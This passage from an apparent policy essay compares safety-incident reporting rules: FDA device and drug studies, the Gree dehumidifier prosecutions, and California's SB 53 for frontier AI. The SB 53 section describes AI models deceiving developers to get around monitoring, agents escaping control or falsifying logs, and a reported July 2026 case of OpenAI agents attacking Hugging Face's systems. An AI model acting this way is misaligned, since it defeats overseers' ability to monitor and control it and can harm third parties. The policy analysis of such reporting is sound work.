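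Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices. Three manufacturers sent 54.8% of the late reports, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, and 13 devices out of more than 88,000 accounted for 50.4%, according to Medical Device Network. Those devices included infusion pumps and glucose monitors, which patients depend on every day.

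BD, a large maker of infusion pumps, was among the manufacturers with the most late reports. Its spokesman told MedTech Dive that after an FDA inspection in March 2020, the company had reviewed 2 million service records dating from 2018 and reported the events it found. If this is right, many of BD's late reports are a sign that enforcement worked, and a competitor that never searched its old service records would have looked more punctual in the study. This doesn't excuse BD, which already had the information in its records, but it does mean that the manufacturers with the most late reports aren't necessarily the worst offenders.

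The study could also have missed some late reports. The public database does not show which events required a five-day report, so a report that arrived on day 25 would have seemed on time even if it was due on day five.

Everhart and colleagues could not tell why companies reported late. They argued that the deadline is feasible, since 71% of reports met it, and that weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to expect the FDA to tolerate late reports. They wanted the FDA to send more warning letters, refuse electronic reports that lack the date of notice, and consider publishing a list of late reporters. Requiring the date seems the easiest of these to justify, because a company can currently avoid showing that it was late by leaving the field blank.

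### An older measurement for drugs

The comparable figures for drugs are more than a decade old. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) covers 1.6 million reports that the FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014, all due within 15 days. About one in ten (160,383) arrived late.

Reports of deaths were late more often than other reports. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* found that 88.3% of reports were on time when a patient had died, compared with 90.7% otherwise. If the reports of deaths had been as punctual as the others, about 8,000 fewer of them would have been late.

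The researchers acknowledged that companies might take longer to verify a death, but noted that the rule gives them no extra time. Marinovic told Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, that firms were "systematically violating the regulations". This is accurate about the deadline, but a difference of 2.4 percentage points is weak evidence that companies were deliberately holding back reports of deaths. A company that wanted to hide deaths would probably do better to misclassify them, which the FDA had complained about in letters to companies.

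The pattern for devices is the opposite. About 7% of the death reports in the 2025 study were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. One possible reason is that hospitals must send the FDA their own reports of deaths involving devices, which would expose a slow manufacturer. Doctors have no such duty for drugs. They and their patients may report directly to the FDA, but in 2013 only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports came that way. The comparison is rough, because the two studies cover different periods and deadlines, and device makers often misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions. Still, the difference is what we would expect if companies were more careful about events that someone else would report.

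Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the drug study and later worked on the device study, blamed the delays partly on the lack of any disciplinary action against those who report late.

### The events nobody reported

Both studies measured how long reports took to arrive, so neither covers events that companies never reported. The same analysis of EndoVascular, run just before the company confessed in March 2001, would have included only the 172 reports it had filed and missed the 2,628 it had not. If those 172 were on time, the company could have ranked among the more punctual in the industry.

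The dates have a similar weakness because the manufacturer supplies them. A company that learns of an injury in January but records it as received in June appears to have met its deadline. For this reason, Ma and his colleagues thought their estimate was too low.

Finding unreported events requires a record that the manufacturer does not control. In an editorial published with the device study, researchers at Harvard Medical School called for active surveillance, which would search data from routine medical care for signs of harm. This would help most with injuries and deaths, which usually appear in a patient's records. A malfunction that a nurse corrected in ten seconds may not appear there, so the FDA would still depend on the manufacturer's files and on people like the seven employees in Menlo Park to learn about it.

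### Reports the public could not see

Until 2019, doctors and patients also could not look up many of the events that manufacturers had reported. The FDA can exempt a manufacturer from any part of the device-reporting rules, or let it report quarterly or annually. From the late 1990s it used this power to run a program called Alternative Summary Reporting. For problems that the FDA considered well understood, makers of certain devices could send a periodic spreadsheet with a line for each event instead of individual reports. The agency did not put the spreadsheets in MAUDE.

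The FDA wanted summaries because its reviewers were receiving thousands of nearly identical reports about familiar complications, and it wanted them to spend their time on new problems. This is a reasonable concern, and NHTSA has also struggled with the volume of its early-warning data. But saving reviewers' time doesn't explain why the summaries should be kept from the public.

In March 2019 Kaiser Health News, a nonprofit news service, reported that manufacturers had sent the FDA reports of at least 1.1 million incidents through the program since 2016. In the most striking example, the public database, MAUDE, held fewer than 100 reports of surgical stapler injuries and malfunctions for 2016, while the FDA's internal files held nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who had checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have been badly misled. The FDA ended the program in 2019 and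 published the old reports.

The manufacturers had not concealed anything from the FDA, which had told them they could report this way. But the practice weakened outside scrutiny, because nobody outside the FDA could have compared staplers fairly. The Center for Auto Safety had relied on that kind of comparison when it showed that Honda's numbers were implausibly low next to those of other carmakers.

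A narrower program has taken its place. Manufacturers can report many malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, in quarterly summaries that appear in MAUDE. The FDA's latest changes to the program (Federal Register, 2024) apply to malfunctions that manufacturers learned of on or after August 29, 2024. A summary can cover many similar malfunctions, so counting reports will still underestimate the number of failures.

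### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, FDA inspectors spent almost four weeks at the New Jersey offices of Novo Nordisk, the maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, checking whether the company had reported side effects as the law requires. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2026), dated March 5, describes "serious violations". According to BioSpace, the inspectors found reports of serious and unexpected events that Novo had not promptly investigated as 15-day alerts. Novo had also failed to follow its own procedure, which called for two follow-up contacts with the person who reported a side effect. The cases included two deaths in 2024 and a suicide.

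The FDA did not say that the drug had caused any of these deaths, HealthDay reported. Ozempic has so many users that some will die of unrelated causes in any month. The FDA wants all the serious cases quickly so that it can judge whether there are more than chance would explain. Novo said it would address the agency's concerns "expeditiously and holistically", according to Bloomberg Law's *Novo Warned on Lax Reporting of Ozempic Side Effects, Deaths* (2026). The company also said it had been working on a plan since the inspection.

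*Novo Nordisk gets FDA warning letter for adverse event reporting violations* (Eglovitch, 2026) notes that the FDA inspected Novo Nordisk as part of a standing monitoring program. Inspectors could compare the company's own files with what it had sent to the FDA, which is a much better way to find missing reports than reading the ones it submitted. But the warning letter came almost 13 months after the inspection ended and imposed no penalty. Executives at another drug company who read it would learn that the FDA can find unreported cases and that a first offender gets time to correct its violations.

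Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators in 2021 because their noise-dampening foam was breaking down. Reporters at ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that the company had accumulated thousands of adverse-event reports before it notified the FDA. A federal court ordered the company's subsidiary Philips Respironics to make safety improvements. But when CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, reviewed the case after a government audit in December 2025, neither the company nor any employee had faced a fine or prison.

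CEPR also noted that the FDA had ordered only four device recalls since Congress gave it the power in 1990, while manufacturers began 3,934 between 2020 and 2024. That could mean that the agency is reluctant to use the power, or that companies usually agree to a recall before the agency orders one. The figures are not enough to tell which, because they do not show how long each company knew about the problem before it acted.

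## Consumer products: the Gree executives imprisoned for reporting late

In June 2025, a federal judge in Los Angeles sentenced two sellers of household dehumidifiers, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, to more than three years each in prison. They had waited about six months to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) that their machines were catching fire. They were the first people convicted of failing to report under the 1972 Consumer Product Safety Act.

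### The 24-hour duty

According to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC's 2024 Year in Review*, section 15(b) of the Act requires a company to report when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of injury or death. The company must report "immediately", which the CPSC's rules define as within 24 hours.

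A company must report once it has information pointing to a dangerous defect, so it has less room than a carmaker to say that it is still deciding. An unsure company may investigate, ordinarily for no more than ten working days. After that, the CPSC treats it as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found. The rules also allow about five working days for information to reach the chief executive from the employee who receives it.

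CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set the maximum civil penalties from January 2022 at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. The cap for a series is about an eighth of NHTSA's cap under vehicle law. The next five-yearly adjustment was due by December 1, 2026.

A knowing and willful failure to report is a felony with a maximum sentence of five years. Before 2008 it was a misdemeanor. The duty to report binds individual directors, officers and agents as well as the company. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone was hurt, although they do under the TREAD Act's criminal provision.

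### What Gree's executives knew and said

Gree Electric Appliances of Zhuhai, a large Chinese manufacturer, made the dehumidifiers, and Gree USA, a California company, sold them to American retailers. The manufacturer owned most of Gree USA through a Hong Kong subsidiary, but Loh, Gree USA's chief executive, ran the company with his brother and Chu, its chief administrative officer. The three men owned the rest of Gree USA, and their own company, MJC America, sold the same dehumidifiers.

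Gree's *Statement of Facts* (2021), which the Gree companies accepted when they settled with prosecutors, gives the best account of what followed. On July 26, 2012, Loh saw a video of one of the dehumidifiers burning. He sent it to a manager in Hong Kong, called it "scarey" to watch, and warned of lawsuits and a recall costing millions. The fire was the third reported in about two months involving a Gree appliance.

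In early September, Gree USA tested machines from its own warehouse and found that they burned. Loh told the Hong Kong manager that he planned to inform the CPSC. The manager replied that the Chinese parent would "fully indemnify Gree USA for any expense and responsibility". On September 10, Loh wrote directly to the chairperson in Zhuhai but got no answer. He said headquarters had told him not to report, and warned that anyone who withheld such information could face criminal prosecution.

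The crucial meeting took place at Gree USA's offices on September 19, and the participants agreed to record it. The Hong Kong manager said Gree had found two defects: the compressor could overheat, and the surrounding plastic did not meet the fire-resistance standard of UL, an American product-safety organization. He wanted to put off a recall for six to nine months to protect sales, and he predicted few fires in the meantime because the weather would be cool. When Loh suggested an outside test, the manager urged him against it because it would show that the plastic failed. Prosecutors quoted the plan to "handle it cold" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024).

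Loh seems to have wavered. Two days later he wrote that Gree USA's officers had decided to report, and on September 28 he threatened to do so without the parent company's consent, but no one did. New reports of fires arrived in October, despite the cooler weather. In November an independent laboratory confirmed that the compressors could overheat, and a lawyer advised Loh to report immediately. The companies' insurer recommended the same in January.

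The companies first reported on March 14, 2013, 176 days after the September meeting, and did not mention the defects. In a fuller report on April 30, they described the dehumidifiers as "safe for use as intended". A week earlier, Chu had received test results showing that the plastic in four of them failed the UL standard. The companies kept selling the dehumidifiers until June and recalled 2.2 million of them in September 2013.

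Consumers have reported more than 2,000 incidents, including 450 fires. One couple bought a dehumidifier in December 2012, three months after the meeting, and it set their house on fire in 2017. The fire caused at least $528,300 in damage and forced them into temporary housing for about 11 months. If the companies had reported in September 2012 and stopped selling, the couple could not have bought that machine new. But an earlier report would not have prevented every fire. A woman who died in 2019 had a dehumidifier from 2011 that was still in her home almost six years after the recall.

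### Delay as a business plan

Gree planned to delay its report rather than hide the defect permanently. House fires leave evidence and insurers investigate them, so the managers could expect the CPSC to find out eventually. The delay let the companies keep selling dehumidifiers. From September 2012 to April 2013, they received about $39 million from dehumidifiers, including $9.5 million from defective ones.

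In 2016 Gree agreed to pay a civil penalty of $15.45 million, then the largest in the CPSC's history. The penalty was about 40% of that revenue, so it may have exceeded the profit on those sales. But the managers also wanted to protect Gree's reputation and its sales in later seasons, and in 2012 they could not have known whether Gree would be fined at all. A company could easily choose a certain gain this year over a possible fine four years later.

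In the criminal case, Gree USA pleaded guilty in 2021 to failing to report, while the Chinese parent and the Hong Kong subsidiary entered a deferred prosecution agreement. The companies agreed to pay $91 million, nearly six times the civil penalty, and to compensate victims who had not yet been paid. The caps on CPSC civil penalties do not apply to criminal fines, which can reach twice the gain or loss from the offense.

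### The trial of Chu and Loh

Prosecutors had indicted the two executives in March 2019. In November 2023, a jury convicted both men of conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the CPSC, and of knowingly and willfully failing to report. It acquitted them of wire fraud, MyNewsLA reported.

That acquittal suggests why a specific crime of failing to report is useful. If prosecutors had charged only wire fraud, as they did with Toyota, both men would have gone free.

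Prosecutors asked for ten years each, and the defense asked for probation. On June 16, 2025, Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40, followed by three years of supervised release. She fined Chu $5,000 and Loh $12,000. *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (Courthouse News, 2025) quotes her as saying that their reputation and financial security "were more important to them than the risk to consumers". The *Amended Judgment and Probation/Commitment Order* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025) required Loh to surrender by September 15.

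Both men appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

Loh's lawyer, Richard Steingard, complained of a "two-tiered system" in which the American managers went to prison while the Chinese executives who had pressed for the delay faced no charges. Gree's own admissions partly support his complaint, since they show that the parent company wanted the delay and discouraged testing. But they also show that Loh understood the law and ignored his lawyer's advice. A prosecutor told the court that it was practically impossible to charge people living in China. The threat of prison may therefore do little to restrain a foreign manufacturer unless its managers in the United States fear it enough to refuse the company's instructions.

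### Why prison changes the calculation

A fine can do little to change a company's behavior. Johnson Health Tech, a Taiwanese maker of exercise equipment, and an importer paid $500,000 in 2005 over unreported problems with treadmills (CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Co. and Horizon Fitness Inc. to Pay $500,000 Penalty*). Johnson paid another $3 million in 2015 over other fitness machines. In August 2026 one of its American subsidiaries agreed to pay $16.875 million, close to the maximum, for failing to report a treadmill defect immediately (CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026)). By then there had been hundreds of incidents and dozens of injuries, according to the *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026).

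In *Strong Enforcement Tools Are Needed to Protect Americans from Unsafe Products*, Griffin (2026) calls such fines "the cost of doing business". One of her examples is HSN, a shopping network that had received about 400 complaints and 91 reports of injury before it first reported a defect in its handheld steamers. It paid $16 million in 2023, or about $3 for each of the 5.4 million steamers.

A fine on the company affects an executive only through his pay, his shares or his job. In Gree's case, the parent had promised to cover the American company's costs, but Loh would have to serve any prison sentence himself.

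Prison deters only an executive who thinks it is a real possibility. After sales ended, Loh and Chu received bonuses of more than $6 million for their work on the dehumidifiers. Suppose an executive expects to gain $3 million by staying silent. If he thinks the chance of prison is 1%, the threat will deter him only if avoiding the sentence is worth more than $300 million to him. If he thinks the chance is 50%, avoiding the sentence only has to be worth more than $6 million.

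In September 2012, Loh could reasonably have thought prosecution very unlikely, since the government had never prosecuted anyone for this offense. He knew about the criminal penalty and warned his superiors about it, but still did not report. The five-year maximum sentence Congress introduced in 2008 did not stop him, so any deterrent effect would have to come from applying it to him and Chu.

Fischer expected executives to learn about the case from their lawyers. She was probably right, because Arnold & Porter (2025), Cooley and the law-firm blog Retail Consumer Products Law all wrote about the sentences that month. It is harder to tell whether their clients now report sooner. The sentences came more than 12 years after Gree's first report, and an executive near retirement might give less weight to a punishment that far off.

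### Over-reporting and missing records

Critics of personal criminal liability worry that managers will report every complaint to protect themselves. The wording of section 15(b) makes this plausible, because people can disagree about which defects "could" create a substantial hazard. The CPSC is a small agency responsible for more than 15,000 kinds of product, and many trivial reports could delay its response to serious ones.

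The criminal provision should limit this effect, since an honest mistake about whether to report is not a knowing and willful violation. NHTSA and the FDA struggle to review the volume of reports they receive, but this is weak evidence for the objection because their rules require most of those reports. The penalties against HSN and Johnson suggest that late reporting remains a problem for the CPSC, although most of the conduct behind them probably predates the Gree sentences.

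A more serious objection is that staff will stop writing things down. Prosecutors proved their case with Chu and Loh's own emails, presentations and recorded meeting, so a cynical manager might conclude that it is safer not to keep records. The civil rules partly counter this by presuming knowledge, but criminal liability depends on what a person actually knew, which is harder to prove without documents.

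The evidence for this objection is mixed. General Motors taught its engineers to avoid words such as "defect" when late defect notices carried no specific criminal penalty, so lawsuits and civil fines may be enough to make companies careful about their records. The Hong Kong manager's advice against an outside test also came years before any prosecution under the Act. Fear of prosecution can also lead people to create records. Loh put his warnings to the parent company in writing, perhaps partly so that he could later blame it for the delay.

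None of this measures the effect of the Gree convictions. A researcher could compare the number of section 15(b) reports before and after the verdict and the sentences, along with the share that led to recalls. If the number rose and the share fell, that would support the over-reporting objection. Missing records would be harder to measure, except by comparing the internal files of companies that later came under investigation.

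### What the CPSC can still enforce

President Trump removed the CPSC's three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, and in July the Supreme Court allowed the removals to stand while the commissioners' lawsuit continued. Doug Dziak left in August, so Peter Feldman became the only commissioner at an agency designed for five. The White House nominated Brien Lorenze to Dziak's seat in June 2026, and consumer groups opposed the nomination. Feldman was still acting chairman in late October.

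The agency has nevertheless continued to penalize late reporting. Besides the Johnson settlement, it obtained $8.5 million from Daikin, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, in June 2026 over a fire hazard (Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman*). Buchalter (2026) describes another settlement, for $11.5 million. Johnson must also create a permanent product-safety post, undergo annual audits and report to the CPSC for three years, which should make a fourth violation easier to detect. These were all settlements, however, and a company that contested a penalty could question whether Feldman had the power to act alone, because the Act ordinarily requires at least two commissioners for a quorum.

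The future of criminal enforcement is less certain. The Justice Department has closed the Consumer Protection Branch, which helped prosecute Chu and Loh, and divided its work between two new units, according to Arnold & Porter's *Consumer Protection Still Open for Business* (2026). The CPSC has also said it will shift its criminal referrals toward intentional violations and away from offenses that require no proof of intent (Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Signals New Approach to Criminal Regulatory Enforcement*). That shift should make little difference in a case like Gree's, because failing to report is a crime only if it is knowing and willful.

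Some signs suggest that prosecutions will continue. A May 1, 2026 post in the Open Legal Blog Archive concerns another criminal sentencing over reporting failures, in a case involving the company Royal Sovereign. The CPSC appointed a chief enforcement officer in September, and Feldman gave a speech on criminal enforcement in October (CPSC (2026)). But the agency can only refer cases to prosecutors, who may be slower to take on a case like Gree now that the branch that spent years on it is gone.

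Feldman suggested in 2021 that Congress might need to rethink the civil caps, which he feared were too low for the largest online retailers. A Senate bill introduced in August 2026 would abolish the cap on penalties for a related series of violations and raise the statutory maximum for each violation from $100,000, before inflation adjustments, to $250,000. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection* (2026) announced a House version on November 20. Abolishing the series cap would matter more than raising the maximum per violation, because a company that sold millions of defective products could no longer know in advance the maximum civil penalty for failing to report them.

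## California's SB 53: what must be reported, and what silence costs

California was the first state to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report safety incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, and for most kinds of incident they owe no report until harm has occurred. Gree's executives, by contrast, had 24 hours to report once they had evidence of a dangerous defect, whether or not a fire had hurt anyone.

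### Who must report

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started to train such a model. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has extra duties. The main one is to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

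Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. SB 53 therefore sets no fine for a start-up that fails to report an incident, even if it spends billions of dollars on training before it earns much revenue. The Attorney General might still be able to take action against it under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in force.

Much of the reporting duty depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

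- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Legislature excluded risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. It also excluded losses in the value of a company's shares from property damage. A chatbot that gave harmful medical advice to thousands of people over a year would fall outside the definition, because the injuries would not come from a single incident and the model would not have done any of the three things it lists.

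### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
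4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Stolen weights are dangerous because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose a criminal group steals a model in March and uses it in November to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer doesn't have to report the theft to the state in March. It has to report in November, but only if it learns that the attackers used its model, which they have good reason to hide. If nobody is ever hurt, the theft is a near miss, and the developer can legally keep it secret.

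Property damage without any injury can trigger a report only if it counts as harm from a catastrophic risk. On the most natural reading, the damage must exceed $1 billion, or more than 50 people must be killed or seriously injured. The authorities would almost certainly know about a disaster that large, but they might need a report to learn that an AI model had contributed to it.

The rule on loss of control has a similar gap. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and injures one person, the developer must report it. If the agent destroys data worth $900 million but nobody is hurt, the developer must report it only if the agent also deceived the developer as described in the last item on the list. The state said that the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first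 AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Deception is the only trigger that requires no harm, so it is the closest thing in SB 53 to the malfunction reports that device makers send the FDA. But it has several conditions. An agent that openly switched off a monitoring program might not have deceived anyone. An agent that falsified its logs in a test designed to elicit deception would be exempt. This exemption is sensible, because developers would have a reason to run fewer of these tests if they had to report every deception they found. If the agent falsified its logs during ordinary coding work, the developer would still have to decide whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Competent researchers could disagree about that, and a developer that prefers not to report can choose the less serious interpretation.

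### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

Developers must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, within 15 days of "discovering" them. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

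SB 53 does not define "discovering". The FDA's 30-day reporting period starts when any employee of a device maker has the relevant information, and the CPSC presumes that a company knows what a careful company would have found out. SB 53 has neither rule, so its text allows a developer to argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when its safety team concluded that the event met the whole definition, much as General Motors waited for a committee to declare a defect. A court might reject that argument.

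A developer that learns more after filing a report may amend it but does not have to, whereas Cruise had to revisit its first report after ten days.

If a critical safety incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a September 11 hearing, gives the example of a developer discovering that its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon. The developer would alert law enforcement at once and still have to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

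The final wording may not cover that example, because the 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. A bioweapon that nobody has released has not yet caused harm, so the event would fit none of the four definitions unless the model had also deceived its developer. Most developers would presumably call the police anyway, but SB 53 does not clearly require them to.

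### Summaries of risk from internal use

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Large frontier developers must therefore send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set and communicate in writing.

A developer's summary of its internal-use risk assessments, like a carmaker's early-warning report, is due on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. But NHTSA tells carmakers exactly which claims and complaints to count, while a developer decides what goes into its summary. The summary has to cover only assessments the developer has made, so a company that rarely assesses its internal models has little to send. The main check on this is the developer's published framework, which must describe how it assesses risks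 from internal use. A developer that promises monthly assessments in its framework and then skips them has violated the framework and can be fined.

### Who can read the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public-records law. The Legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

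Each year, the office must also send the Legislature and the Governor a report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. LAist's *Scared of artificial intelligence?* points out that the public will not learn from these reports which models were involved.

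Confidentiality gives developers less to lose by reporting, because they can do so without alarming customers or informing rivals. But it also prevents outsiders from looking for missing reports by comparing AI developers' figures, as the Center for Auto Safety did with carmakers'. If the first annual report lists no incidents, readers will not know whether none occurred or developers failed to report them.

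### Silence and false statements

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty, and the Attorney General does not have to prove that it meant to hide anything. A developer that misses the deadline through carelessness has still broken the law, though the court must base the penalty on how severe the violation was.

The other rule prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", so an executive who sincerely but carelessly assured the public that a model could not help make a weapon would not be protected.

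This ban covers private as well as public statements, so it should also cover a misleading account of catastrophic risk in a report to the state. It may apply even where the developer had no duty to report. For example, a developer does not have to report a theft of its weights that causes no injury. But if it tells customers that no outsider has ever obtained its weights, it may have made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. As with General Motors, a company can face penalties for a reassuring statement that it would not have faced for staying silent.

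Either kind of violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. SB 53 has no prison sentences, fines on individual managers or daily penalties. At NHTSA's current daily rate, the penalty for a single late report passes $1 million on the 36th day. In California, it is unclear whether a report that is a year late could cost more than $1 million. But the Attorney General could treat one cover-up as several violations, such as failing to report, misleading the public, and ignoring the incident procedures in the company's own framework.

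### Five years for redacted documents

SB 53's only record-retention rule concerns redactions. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, a developer may redact parts of the documents it has to publish, but it must then keep the unredacted information for five years.

Developers have no general duty to keep incident logs, test results or staff messages about a model's behavior. Unlike device makers, they also do not have to record why they decided that an event was not reportable. If a developer decided that a deceptive model had not raised the risk of catastrophe, an investigator two years later might find no record of the discussion.

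A developer can fill this gap itself through its framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the developer promises there to keep logs for ten years, deleting them early becomes a violation. But a company that expects to have something to hide is unlikely to make that promise.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The state has weak means of verifying incident reporting. SB 53 does not authorize the Office of Emergency Services to inspect a developer's files. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but first needs some reason to suspect that a report is missing. Ziosi concludes that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

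### What legislators cut

SB 53 was the second such bill from Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model and to undergo outside audits. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

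Wiener's new bill was stronger in the summer of 2025 than when it became law. The draft provisions in the left-hand column below come from a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and include amendments Wiener had accepted.

| Subject | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
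| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model reaching one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
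| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The draft would have covered several kinds of near miss. A developer would have had to report the theft of its weights within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the theft put lives in imminent danger. It would also have had to tell the state when a model first crossed a threshold the developer itself considered dangerous. That rule would have been fairly easy to apply, because developers already test for such thresholds before release.

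The cut in the maximum penalty benefits only the worst repeat offenders. In the July draft, the $10 million maximum applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The maximum for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody would have cost at most $10,000, and a first offender would have had 30 days to correct it without any penalty. The final law could therefore be harsher than the draft toward a company that makes an honest mistake.

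According to the committee's September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted changes in September. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, said that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

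The complaint about the deadline is weak, because the state asks only for a short statement and lets the developer amend it. The request for time to correct violations is reasonable for a web page published late, but applying it to incident reports would remove the reason to file them. A developer could say nothing, wait to see whether the Attorney General found out, and then report without penalty. In the earlier model, F would be zero, so the developer would never be worse off for staying silent than for reporting.

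The trade groups had a better argument about which companies the bill covered. They pointed out that small firms can build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and said the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue. They also worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal the reports from the state. Legislators partly addressed the concern about theft by replacing published assessments with confidential summaries and restricting access to those summaries.

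If a developer has to report unauthorized access to model weights only after it causes actual harm, the state may learn of a stolen model too late to prevent its misuse. The harm requirement has some justification, because unauthorized access could include an engineer who opened a file without the right permission, and an agency new to AI could overlook a serious theft among hundreds of such reports. But the Legislature could have excluded trivial access and still required developers to report theft.

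The committee argued for audits in July by saying that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. Critics replied that the field had too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. These were good reasons to delay the requirement but weaker reasons to drop it, so the draft set a date of 2030.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported SB 53. The company said that the bill would formalize what it and several competitors already did, and that without such a law developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

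### Thirteen minutes of revenue

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, The Next Web wrote in November. That is about $75,500 a minute over the quarter's 92 days. At that rate, OpenAI would take in enough to cover the maximum penalty for a violation in about 13 minutes.

How well the fine deters concealment depends on how much reporting would cost the company. If an honest report would lead OpenAI to delay a product and lose $500 million, less than five days of its revenue, a $1 million fine deters concealment only if the company thinks its chance of being caught is at least about 99.8%. The table reverses the calculation and shows how much reporting can cost before the fine stops deterring concealment.

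| Detection probability | Highest reporting cost at which a $1 million fine deters concealment |
|---|---|
| 10% | about $111,000 |
| 50% | $1 million |
| 90% | $9 million |
| 99% | $99 million |

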